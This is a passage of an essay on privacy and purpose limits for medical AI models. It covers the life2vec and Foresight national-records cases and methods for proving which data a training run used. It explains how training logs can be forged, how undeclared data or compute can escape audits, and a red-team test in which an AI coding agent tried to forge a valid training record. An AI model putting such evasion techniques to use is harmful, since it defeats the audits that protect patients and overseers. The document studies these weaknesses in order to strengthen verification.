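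Attackers can get around the limits. A service that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" reveals less than one that returns a percentage, but attacks that use only these labels can still succeed. A cap on queries applies to each account, and people can open more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite one AI company's report that campaigns to train imitations of its model used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. DARE UK recommends that an outside party test any query limits.

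Who receives the model also matters legally, because under the draft guidelines the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another, depending on what else they know and could do. A published model may not be anonymous even if the researchers in the enclave can't name a single patient, since it will also reach relatives, colleagues and family doctors who know a great deal about particular patients. The hospital can't rely on a contract alone, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on identifying people as equivalent to a legal one, given that the parties can change or ignore the contract.

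A query service also keeps a log. An auditor could use it to see that an insurer had sent charts to the sepsis model, which nobody could see if the insurer had its own copy of the model. The log would not show why a hospital asked about a particular patient or who it shared the answer with.

### Should only findings leave?

Some critics would keep even a well-tested model inside the enclave. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, wrote *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) in response to Foresight, a model trained on health records from across England. The paper argues that researchers can do all the testing inside the enclave, since any computer able to train a model can also test it. It says new knowledge should leave instead of the model, for example the finding that a certain drug helps certain patients. Doctors can read and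 challenge such a finding, and output checkers already know how to review it, but neither is true of a file of several gigabytes "which may include patient data".

Keeping the model inside the enclave would solve most of the problems in this procedure. It would also give the sepsis patient something close to what she wanted, because an insurer cannot run a model that never leaves. How much this would limit the research depends on its aim. If the aim is to learn which signs precede sepsis, a published list of them may be enough. If it is to warn nurses some hours ahead, the model has to run on data from the wards, and a list of signs might miss the combinations that made the model worth training. DARE UK assumes that models must leave the enclave to be useful. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) adds the scientific objection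 that other researchers cannot reproduce results if nobody can export the model.

Hosting the model answers part of both objections, but it requires running a medical service around the clock. That burden seems justified for a model trained on the records of people who never agreed to it. But keeping all small models in the enclave, even those that pass a validated test, would sacrifice a good deal of useful medicine for little extra privacy.

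### Predictions about people who were never in the data

These tests have little to do with purpose, as one of the EDPB's examples shows. A bank's anonymised dataset of old loans shows that people with a certain combination of characteristics often fail to repay, so the bank concludes that a new applicant with those characteristics is a bad risk. The dataset can still meet the No Inference criterion, because the applicant was never in it and the bank's conclusion is based on other people's loans.

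The same holds for an insurer that uses the sepsis model to turn away frail applicants. If an applicant's records were not in D, removing them changes nothing, so A(D) and A(D′) are the same model and comparing them cannot detect any harm to her. Differential privacy has the same limitation. Even if a patient's records were in D, the insurer could use a model that reveals nothing about her in particular to predict, quite accurately, that she will be expensive.

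Passing the tests may weaken the hospital's control over the model, because data protection law may no longer apply to weights that count as anonymous. DARE UK recommends including conditions in the licence of any model that leaves an enclave. A condition against use in insurance would let the hospital sue if it discovered such use.

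## Two models trained on national records: life2vec in Denmark and Foresight in England

Researchers trained life2vec on the records of most of Denmark's population and Foresight on the records of most of England's. They kept the weights of both models inside enclaves, so no insurer could get a copy. Doctors' leaders in England still objected to Foresight, because family doctors had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19 and the model seemed to have a much wider purpose.

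### life2vec

Statistics Denmark, the national statistical agency, holds registers that record residents' lives under their personal identity numbers. Approved researchers analyse them in the agency's enclave, where codes replace the identity numbers. Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a model called life2vec there and presented it in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023).

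The life2vec researchers wrote out each person's life as a sequence of dated events, much like the words of a text. An event might be a hospital diagnosis, a change of job or a salary in a certain band. They first trained the model on health and work records from 2008 to 2015 to fill in events they had hidden. They then fine-tuned it to answer particular questions, such as whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. In a test group half of whom had died, it was right about 78 percent of the time, more often than life tables and several other methods. It also predicted better than chance how people had answered questions about how outgoing they were.

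A 78 percent success rate is little help in predicting whether any one person will die. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 people of that age die within four years, and the model is right about 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who live. It would flag about 12 of the 15 who die, but also 217 of the 985 who live, so 95 percent of the people it flagged would survive. An insurer would still want the model, because the flagged group would die at about twelve times the rate of everyone else.

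Lehmann told reporters that insurers should not use life2vec, since insurance depends on people sharing risks that nobody can foresee. Tina Eliassi-Rad, another of the researchers, said that nobody should use it to make predictions about real people. The team published its code but not the weights, which remain in Statistics Denmark's system, where companies and the public cannot access them. The team has also warned of fraudulent websites that offer death predictions in life2vec's name.

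Danish law allows research like this without consent if it is important enough to society, and forbids using the data later for anything except research or statistics. This only-for rule is easy to keep because predicting deaths and predicting personalities both count as research. An auditor would mainly have to check that nobody uses the model to make decisions about people, which Statistics Denmark can largely prevent by controlling who runs it.

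### Foresight's training run

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, also has an enclave. Researchers from University College London and King's College London used it to train Foresight, a model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version, which learned from medical terms that software picked out of doctors' notes at two London hospital trusts and a hospital in Boston. The national version learned from coded entries, such as diagnoses, operations and prescriptions.

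According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is roughly 175 events per person. Given a patient's history, the model assigns a probability to every possible next event. To estimate the risk of a stroke, the researchers can have the model continue the same history many times and count the continuations that include one. If 60 of 1,000 do, the estimated risk is 6 percent. They can estimate the risk of any other type of event in the same way, without training a new model.

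Simon Ellershaw, one of the researchers, reports in a set of slides, *Foresight* (2025), that training took four days on eight Nvidia chips and produced a model with 243 million weights. The researchers borrowed only the architecture of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and started from random weights, though people sometimes call Foresight a Llama 2 model. Starting from random weights makes an audit easier, because the model inherited nothing from Meta's training data.

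At four bytes each, the weights take up just under a gigabyte, or about 17 bytes per person. The model therefore cannot have stored 175 events for everyone, although it could have memorised some unusual histories. The campaign group medConfidential alleges in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the team never assessed how it would prove that the weights contained no personal data.

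An outsider cannot tell exactly which records the run used. *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register from Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that arranges access to health records for researchers, lists 29 datasets, including general practice, hospital, vaccination, maternity and mental health data. Ellershaw's slides mention eight datasets and about 8 billion events, while Ellershaw's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The team trained several versions of the model, which may explain the differences, but nobody has published a record that matches each version to its data.

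medConfidential found another gap in a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that the team published in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a post from later that year, the preprint's list of datasets leaves out the health service's best data on ethnicity, even though the researchers had stressed that the model should represent the whole population. The group alleges that every project in HDR UK's part of the enclave could reach all the data there, so nobody outside can tell whether the team used it.

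### What the records were for

In 2020 the health service began collecting coded records from family doctors for pandemic planning and research. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* confirms that the original legal direction covers only Covid-19 purposes, and Ellershaw's slides repeat this restriction several times.

The data agreement the Foresight team worked under dates from the same year. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a copy of the official register, gives the agreement's original purpose as studying how cardiovascular disease affects Covid-19 and vice versa. Results were to contain only aggregate figures, with small numbers left out. The universities in the agreement later took on Covid projects well outside cardiovascular disease, including one on fatty liver disease.

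The purpose widened from one document to the next:

| Document | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Data agreement, 2020 | To study the links between Covid-19 and cardiovascular disease |
| Foresight's register entry, approved December 2023 | To build a general model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", with possible uses in screening and simulated drug trials |
| Press announcement, May 2025 | To predict events such as heart attacks early enough to prevent them |
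| Ellershaw's slides, 2025 | To show that the health service can train AI on national data, to predict direct and indirect effects of Covid-19, and to stimulate debate about using the data more widely |

King's College London looked forward to "more preventative healthcare at scale" in its version of the press announcement. medConfidential alleges that the briefing for journalists barely mentioned the Covid limit and that the web pages were edited after doctors objected. The announcement on the British Heart Foundation's website does mention the limit, but it doesn't show what journalists were told at the time.

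Ellershaw's tests covered the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023. The researchers can defend this breadth because lockdowns and cancelled appointments affected the treatment of nearly every illness, so almost any diagnosis in 2023 could be an indirect effect of the pandemic. But a purpose this broad has the same weakness as CNIL's formula for language models, since it would exclude hardly any medical prediction.

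The planning test would not settle the matter either, because the training run that best predicts the pandemic's effects on 1,500 diseases is probably also the one that best predicts those diseases in general. Here, though, the wider aims don't have to be inferred, because the researchers stated them. Two of the three aims in the slides are not about Covid-19. Studying the pandemic seems to have been a real purpose of the research, but not the only one. medConfidential calls the pandemic a "fig leaf", which goes too far, because the team generated and tested predictions of Covid outcomes.

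### Who approved the project

Baroness Merron, a health minister, described the approval process in two written answers to Parliament. In *NHS*, Merron (2025) said that each project needed approval from a board set up under the agreement and from the health service's representative on that board. In *Medical Records*, Merron (2025) listed 71 projects and confirmed that the health service's independent data advisers had not reviewed any of them individually. The advisers had reviewed the overall agreement eight times, most recently in November 2022, about a year before Foresight began.

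medConfidential argues that this broke NHS England's own rules. Its complaint quotes a published procedure under which a group that includes doctors' representatives also reviews any application involving general practice data. That group had advised on the agreement in 2020 and 2021, but medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in its published advice.

The two sides also disagree about who decided on access. By medConfidential's account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the access decisions and HDR UK none. The group points out that the 2026 preprint lists HDR UK as the first contact for people who want the data, and alleges that HDR UK staff effectively chose the projects. The contact listing is weak evidence of that, because an organisation can receive applications without deciding them. Merron's answers suggest that both bodies took part in the decision.

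### The objection and the pause

On 29 May 2025 a joint IT committee of the doctors' union (the British Medical Association, BMA) and the GPs' professional body (the Royal College of General Practitioners, RCGP) emailed NHS England. According to Ellershaw's slides, the committee recommended that NHS England refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. NHS England paused it the same day.

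The news came out in early June. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said the union had not known anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model. The RCGP wanted to be sure that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England told Pulse that its data protection officer would review the project and recommend whether to take further action.

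NHS England also ended the board's power to approve new projects, according to medConfidential, which cites minutes from 5 June. A week later the independent advisers reviewed the projects that the board had approved but that had not yet started and, by medConfidential's account, did not support most of them. They later accepted revised versions of some, advising that any published results should come from Covid-19 purposes and that applicants should be open about any plan to create models.

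### De-identified records and opt-outs

NHS England and the researchers defend the project mainly on privacy grounds. They say that the records were de-identified, that only approved researchers could see them, and that neither the data nor the model left the enclave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the data or the model. Ellershaw says the model can predict many kinds of medical event but was designed specifically for the pandemic.

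medConfidential does not dispute that the model stayed inside. Its complaint describes the weights as sitting in a locked folder under NHS England's control. But it does dispute that de-identified records are anonymous. The health service replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and patient numbers with a code, yet leaves the dates of medical events unchanged. medConfidential's example is a woman who has given birth three times.

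Foresight's data cover roughly 1,880 days, which allow about 400 million combinations of three birth dates at least nine months apart. Even if 100,000 women had given birth three times in that period, hardly any two would share all three dates. A researcher in the enclave who knew when a friend's three children were born could therefore find her record, and with it everything else in her medical history. The enclave's rules forbid such searches, but the records are still personal data, so purpose limitation applies to them.

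The purpose also affected whose records the team could use. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, but that national opt-out does not apply to pandemic work. medConfidential accepts the exception for genuine Covid research. If Foresight was not a Covid project, the team may have trained it on the records of people who had said no. (The general practice data did leave out patients who had registered a separate objection with their own doctor.)

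### Where the investigations stand

The official reviews have produced little that the public can read. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) record that its advisers received a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session on 7 August 2025. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone asked to see it.

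The only known account of the ICO's conclusions comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. It says the ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own material. By its account, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint. medConfidential also says that HDR UK insisted Foresight was a Covid project, NHS England accepted this, and the ICO accepted that NHS England had accepted it. If that is right, nobody independent compared the training run with the declared purpose. In 2026, medConfidential wrote that the investigation report did not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check its account.

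The project is still paused. According to a passage of the preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and measured their predictive accuracy before the pause, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the enclave. medConfidential asks how the press announcement could include such big promises when nobody outside had seen a result. It also says that HDR UK has never submitted Foresight to the independent advisers, which would be the obvious way to settle whether the project fits the rules.

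Those rules have since changed. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) says the health secretary told the agency in February 2026 to share the pandemic data from family doctors for other research. As with the American census in 1942, the government added a purpose after it had collected the data. But the new purpose covers only studies whose participants have consented or, in some cases, lack the capacity to consent and have representatives who think they would have wanted to take part. Foresight would not qualify, because its researchers did not seek consent from the 57 million people whose records they used.

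### Which control raised the alarm

The enclave kept the data and weights inside and admitted only approved people, as its designers intended. Output checkers never saw any results, and the other controls could not reveal a problem with the purpose, because the board had approved the project and the researchers were doing what they had described.

The doctors objected after the researchers and their partners announced the model to the press. Relying on press announcements is a poor safeguard, since a team that wanted to avoid questions could have kept quiet. Earlier disclosure had not been enough either. medConfidential's complaint quotes the consortium's procedure, which was to publish the title and a plain summary of every approved project on a website. If staff followed this procedure, anyone could have read about Foresight long before May 2025. NHS England had even less excuse for surprise,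 because its representative had to approve the project and it was entitled to a list of projects every three months.

### OpenSAFELY's public log

Another English system, OpenSAFELY, publishes far more about how researchers use patient records. A team led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford built it in 2020 for research on Covid-19. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that supply family doctors' software. Researchers test each program on invented patient records, then submit it to run remotely on the real ones.

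A public website logs each run, showing which project it belongs to, who started it and when, whether it succeeded, and which version of the code it used. Researchers may keep their code private for a limited time while they work, but must eventually publish it. Readers can then see which records the program selected and what it did with them.

If Foresight had run on such a system, an auditor could have seen from the code whether the team used eight datasets or 29, and whether they included the ethnicity data. The log would have dated each training run and matched it to a version of the model. If the team had later used the model to forecast demand for hospital beds, which the poster lists as a possible application, the log would have included that as another job. The auditor would have had good evidence of which data the training run used, and a list of everything else anyone did with the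 records through the platform.

The log would not have settled the argument about purpose, because the same job could serve either aim. But the argument would probably have started sooner, because people who care about the answer are paid or invited to watch. OpenSAFELY (2025) lists representatives of the BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential as members of its oversight group. This also gives Foresight's main critics a stake in a rival system, which matters when weighing their praise for that system.

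A public log is complete only for work that goes through the platform. The software companies hold the same records for doctors' everyday use, and the log doesn't cover what happens to those copies. The patient in the sepsis example would still have to trust the companies not to use their copies of her records for anything else.

It is also unclear how well OpenSAFELY could handle training on a national scale. According to the minutes of the oversight group's June 2025 meeting, some organisations were claiming that "OpenSAFELY can't do AI". The group said this was incorrect because the system controls access to computers and could in principle run a language model on them. But members wanted the team to discuss any such project with them first, to avoid another Foresight, and decided against a demonstration.

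The computing need not be an obstacle. Eight chips running for four days is 768 chip-hours, little more than the undeclared 1 percent in the earlier example of a hundred chips running for a month. Developing the model would be harder. Researchers usually improve a model by looking at the records it gets wrong, but here they would see only summaries and error messages that had already been checked. They could use invented patients to test whether a program runs, but not whether it learns anything useful about real ones. The records are also split between two companies, so a single national model would have to learn in both places, perhaps by passing its weights back and forth. Each transfer might reveal something about the records. Goldacre's team had ideas for an enclave designed for AI on general practice records, but in June 2025 the team still needed funding for it.

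## Proofs of which data a training run used

Researchers who use OpenSAFELY cannot edit the log of what they ran, but a company that trains a model on its own computers writes its own log and could falsify it. Several research groups have therefore designed records of a training run's data, code and intermediate weights that are hard to fake and that an outsider can check.

### Replaying a sample of the steps

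Training is a long series of small calculations, and someone else can repeat any of them. Suppose the company trains the sepsis model on 40,000 charts in batches of 100. One pass over the data takes 400 steps, and ten passes take 4,000. Before training starts, the company gives the auditor hashes of the data, the training code and the starting weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one blood test in one chart gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The company therefore cannot swap the data later. The hospital can also hash the records it lent and check that the hashes match.

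During training, the company saves the weights every 100 steps, which divides the run into 40 segments. The auditor later picks a few segments at random, loads the weights saved at the start of each, and repeats the 100 steps on the declared data. If the company had mixed billing files into one of those segments, the auditor's final weights would differ from the ones the company saved at the end of it.

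The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because the same program does not always produce identical numbers on AI chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the gap between the two results relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the results differ by 0.1, the error is about 1 percent. The auditor has to choose how much error to accept, and a forger can exploit that margin.

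An auditor needs to sample training segments only when a model would cost too much to train twice. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network with about 300,000 weights each, which took between 6 and 25 seconds on one data-centre chip. An auditor with access to the patient charts could repeat every segment of training for a sepsis model that size.

### Forged logs

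Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of replay in 2021, under the name Proof-of-Learning, to settle disputes over who owned a model. The owner could produce a log of the training, while a thief who had copied only the finished weights would need as much computing to make one as the owner had used.

By 2022 other researchers had found ways to forge a training log that passed verification using less computation. Choi and colleagues explain that a forger can choose "random" starting weights already close to the finished ones, so that hardly any training remains to be faked. The forger can instead add noise to the training examples, designed so that each step moves the weights towards the stolen model.

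Checking which data a company used is harder than checking who owns a model, because a company that wants to hide its use of some records may be willing to pay more for a forged proof than it would cost to train a new model. A thief would gain nothing from a forgery that expensive.

A company might not even need to fake a calculation to hide which data it used. In the simplest form of training, each step depends on the data only through the average of the changes computed from the records in the batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and two patients' charts give changes of 2 and 6, for an average of 4. Two other charts that give changes of 3 and 5 have the same average, so either pair produces the same new weight. In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues built a general argument on this, which they called forging. A company that trained on a patient's chart may be able to produce a second log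 that omits her chart but leads to practically the same weights. Both logs would pass a replay, so the weights alone cannot show whether the company used her chart.

An exact match is much harder to find with millions of weights than in this example, but a forger only has to get within the auditor's margin of error. Choi and colleagues note that researchers have forged such logs for small networks. They propose making the company commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The company then can't pick a convenient starting point or search afterwards for batches that happen to fit.

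They also found a way to check segments that the auditor does not replay, and it takes little computation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on, so each saved set of weights should show a jump in performance on the data from the segment before it. The auditor compares these jumps with the changes on examples the model never trained on. Suppose 4 percent of the declared training examples have changes as low as the lowest tenth of those on the unseen examples. If the company had skipped all the declared examples, about 10 percent would be that low, so the auditor can conclude that it skipped at most about 40 percent of them.

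Choi and colleagues' methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computing needed for the original run. But the check on segments that are not replayed is a form of membership inference, and it detects missing data much better than extra data, while the sepsis patient needs to know about both. The auditor also has to see all the data and the weights, and Choi and colleagues accept that she will almost certainly miss a lie about only a few records.

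### Training Witnesses, step by step

In September 2026 Liu and Sharma published a scheme that they call Witnesses, which keeps a record of every training step but is fast enough for language models. A program on the company's own computer writes the record and replays some of the steps as training proceeds. The auditor checks the record later without repeating the training. For each step, the program does the following:

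1. It records a hash of the batch and compressed fingerprints of the weights before the step.
2. It lets the training step run, then records a fingerprint of the new weights.
3. It calculates a random number from everything recorded so far. At the setting used in the tests, this selects 1 percent of steps for replay.
4. If it has selected the step, it repeats the calculation from the same starting point and compares the results.
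5. It signs the entry, which also contains a hash of the previous entry, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The order matters because the company must commit to a step's result before anyone knows whether the program will replay that step. Because the hashes are chained, nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking every later one. The program also limits the size of the training code, since a company could otherwise hide data there instead of including it in the batches.

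Saving all the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the program stores a fingerprint of them. For example, a row of two weights, a and b, might have the fingerprint 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing only one weight changes the fingerprint, but a cheat can keep it the same by changing both, such as by raising a by 0.8 and lowering b by 0.6. If the fingerprint of a row consists of ten such sums, a change that leaves all ten unchanged has to alter at least 11 weights in that row. This makes a hidden change harder to confine to a few weights, where a spot check would probably miss it.

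The largest language model that Liu and Sharma tested had 2.02 billion weights and was trained on two chips. Their scheme made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They also tried to cheat by swapping, adding and removing training text. The scheme caught nearly every attempt that involved as much text as earlier research suggests is needed to deliberately corrupt a model. They also altered a finished model while trying to keep its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint still revealed every meaningful change in the model's behaviour.

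### How many false steps escape

Let p be the share of steps that the program replays and k the number of false steps, meaning those that did not use the declared data in the declared way. If every replay of a false step exposes it, the chance that all k escape is

(1 − p)^k

For the sepsis model, with 4,000 steps and p = 1 percent:

| What the company did | False steps | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
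| Used one undeclared chart once | 1 | 99% |
| Used one undeclared chart in each of the ten passes | 10 | 90% |
| Added billing files to a quarter of one pass | 100 | 37% |
| Added billing files to one whole pass | 400 | 1.8% |
| Added billing files throughout | 4,000 | Practically zero |

The scheme is therefore good at catching a company that secretly trained on a second dataset, but it would probably miss one that added a single patient's data. The program would have to replay about a quarter of the run to have a 95 percent chance of exposing ten false steps.

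The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker than this formula. Their replay checks the fingerprint of the weights, but compares only one randomly chosen weight directly. Suppose a cheat alters 11 weights out of 100 million without changing the fingerprint. Even when the program replays that step, the chance that it compares one of those 11 is about one in nine million. In the worst case that the proof allows, the chance of escaping is

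(1 − p × g/N)^k

where N is the number of weights and g is the smallest number that a hidden change has to alter. With p = 1 percent, g = 11 and N = 100 million, the guaranteed chance of catching a company that cheated in all 4,000 steps is about four in a million.

That worst case is strange, however, because it requires someone to alter the weights directly without changing the running averages that most training methods carry from step to step. The program compares those averages in full. Undeclared data in an ordinary training step normally changes both the averages and the weights, and for that case the proof gives (1 − p)^k. The measured detection rates also closely matched the predicted ones. The formula is a reasonable guide to ordinary cheating, but it isn't guaranteed to hold against a skilled forger.

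Nguyen and colleagues tested similar odds on small networks by replaying ten random segments of each run. When a tenth of a run was invented, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of runs escape detection, and between 31 and 49 percent did. Replaying 29 segments would lower the predicted figure to below 5 percent. Statistical tests on the log could not replace the replay because they rarely distinguished invented segments from real ones. If the auditor announces the randomly drawn segments one by one during training, a company that has seen the last draw can cheat freely for the rest of the run.

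### Asking the record about one patient

To let an auditor search for a particular chart, the Witnesses record also holds a number for every window of L consecutive tokens in the data, where L is a fixed length. If the tokens in a window are d₁ to d_L, the number is the remainder when

d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L

is divided by a large prime number, with a as a fixed constant. The auditor calculates the same numbers for the patient's chart and looks for them in the record. If the training was otherwise honest, finding them shows that the run used that text, and their absence shows that it did not.

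The search finds only exact copies. If the company had rounded every temperature to the nearest degree before training, none of the affected windows would match. To show that a chart was absent, an auditor must either know how the company prepared its data or inspect the data itself. If the auditor has access to the training data as well as the model, Liu and Sharma claim to catch both undeclared data and false claims that something was left out. With the model alone, they claim to catch only undeclared data.

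A hospital should also hesitate to publish such a record. Anyone with a copy of a person's chart could use the record to check whether that person was among the patients, with far more certainty than any membership test gives. Because the windows overlap, someone who knew the constant and the prime could also compare neighbouring numbers and work out many of the tokens in a long enough chart.

### Trust in the program that signs the record

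Because the company controls the computer, the record is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. The mathematical proof assumes that this program cannot sign a false record, for instance because it supplies a cryptographic proof of its own work. Producing such a proof at every step would be slow, so the working version instead hides its signing keys inside deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the company cannot alter, extract or imitate this code. They describe some of the code's defences as "best-effort" because it runs alongside the company's own software.

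In place of a full professional security audit, they gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It failed after eight hours. This is some evidence that the software is not trivially weak, but a company with millions at stake could spend longer trying. An obvious improvement is to run the software on hardware the company cannot tamper with.

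The scheme gives each run a number that the company can use only once, and rejects any run that stops early, so that nobody can keep restarting until the random replays happen to miss the cheating. An auditor should therefore ask how many runs the company abandoned. The scheme also takes the starting weights as given, so if the company fine-tunes an existing model, the record cannot show what data went into that model earlier.

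### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who replays steps has to see the data, and one who relies on Witnesses has to trust a program on the company's computer. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid both. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way to prove that somebody trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything more about the model or the data. The proof does not hide the training method, because the auditor has to know which calculation it covers (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

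An auditor can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers gives a third table. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The auditor can instead multiply both sides of the claim by the same random list of 1,000 numbers and see whether the results agree, which takes about three million. A false claim would almost never pass. Training consists largely of such table multiplications, and zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate checks of this kind, along with commitments that hide the numbers.

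Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, that takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

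Progress has been fast, though. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks, and could prove a step for a network of 10 million weights in under a second. The newer systems that Xia and colleagues compare handle models a thousand times larger, mostly by proving only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The table sets three of these systems beside Witnesses and a proposal by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*:

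| System | What it shows | Weights in the model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | The run followed the record, by sampling | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times normal training time on the largest model |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times normal |
| Akgül and colleagues | The same, and the data obeyed a stated policy | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
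| VeriDP | A step applied differential privacy as declared | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's test | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for a short text |

The systems ran on different hardware, so their performance is only roughly comparable. At VeriLoRA's slowest rate, proving 4,000 steps would take eleven and a half days, compared with about 17 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. A company might accept that delay for a model it plans to use on patients for years, but it could not accept a proportionate delay for a training run that already takes months. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs are feasible even for the largest runs, though Liu and Sharma describe this work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated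 hardware.

zkLLMPoT, the proof that takes the least computation for a large model, would not help the patient much, because it proves how well the finished model performs and not how the company trained it. For the same reason, the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) may be more useful to her. It presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees and works well on tables of data, such as vital signs and blood tests.

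### Proving that fine-tuning obeyed a data policy

Akgül and colleagues' proposal comes closest to a purpose rule. Before training, the company publishes the hash of a document that lists its data sources, their licences, how it prepared the data, and how many examples of each type it may use. It also commits to the dataset through a tree of hashes, in which each hash is calculated from the two below it. To show that a chart belongs to a set of 40,000, the company needs about 16 hashes from the tree, and it can prove that it knows them without revealing which chart it is.

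For every step, the company then proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared method. At the end of each pass, it proves that the totals stayed within the limits. In the experiments, one pass could include at most 600 medical examples, and an auditor could confirm this without reading any of them. The hospital could set a limit of zero for billing files. The policy is in effect an only-for rule about data, because any example outside the permitted categories makes the proof fail.

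Proving 10,000 steps at the faster rate would take just under two days. Combining the proofs took under nine minutes on four chips. The final proof is about 4 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The fine-tuned models did slightly worse at predicting text than ordinary ones. Akgül and colleagues report no violations of the limits. They do not give the model's size, so it is hard to judge whether the proving time, proof size and drop in prediction quality would be similar for a large one.

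The proof also depends on the data being labelled correctly. If the company labels a billing file as a medical note, the proof will count it as a medical note. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make the same point about trusted computing in general, which can show that a program fetched data from a certain source but not that the data is correct. The hospital can avoid this problem by labelling and committing to the records itself before it lends them.

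### Accounting for every other run

All these records describe a run that the company chose to declare, and they are consistent with any purpose that would have led to the same run. To rule out undeclared runs, an auditor could use compute accounting, which checks a data centre's receipts against its capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that declared uses should ideally account for 100 percent of the computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such accounting could support proof that certain operations did not happen.

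Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips. In a week they provide 168,000 chip-hours, and the company hands over these receipts:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running a chatbot | 108,000 |
| Training a language model | 45,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 15,000 |
| Total | 168,000 |

The hours add up, but an hour on a chip can contain more or less work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a customer's computing as

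peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Say the company reports a utilisation of 40 percent for the training job when it was really 44 percent. The job then needed only 40,909 of its 45,000 chip-hours. The other 4,091 were free for something else, and Foresight took only 768.

The auditor could narrow this gap by rerunning part of the declared job and timing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining such tests with sensors outside the chips, which could also pick up the physical traces of different kinds of work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on the data centre's network and re-examining a random sample on isolated machines, so that the evidence does not depend on software the company controls. *Verifiable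 constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes to avoid the adding up by checking that a data centre's jobs have a property that running a model naturally has and training a very advanced one cannot have.

Training a small model would still go undetected. Nguyen and colleagues trained one of their networks on 170,000 records, going through them 25 times in about 25 seconds. That used 0.007 chip-hours, or one part in 24 million of the week's total, and no plausible accounts would be exact enough to show it.

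Even exact accounts would cover only the machines in the data centre. A customer can split work between several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* predicts that these companies will need a shared system for exchanging information. An engineer could still train a small model from copied charts on an ordinary computer, which that system would not cover. The hospital's best protection against this is never to give the company a readable copy of the charts.

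## Hardware that releases data only to approved programs: Google's confidential federated computations

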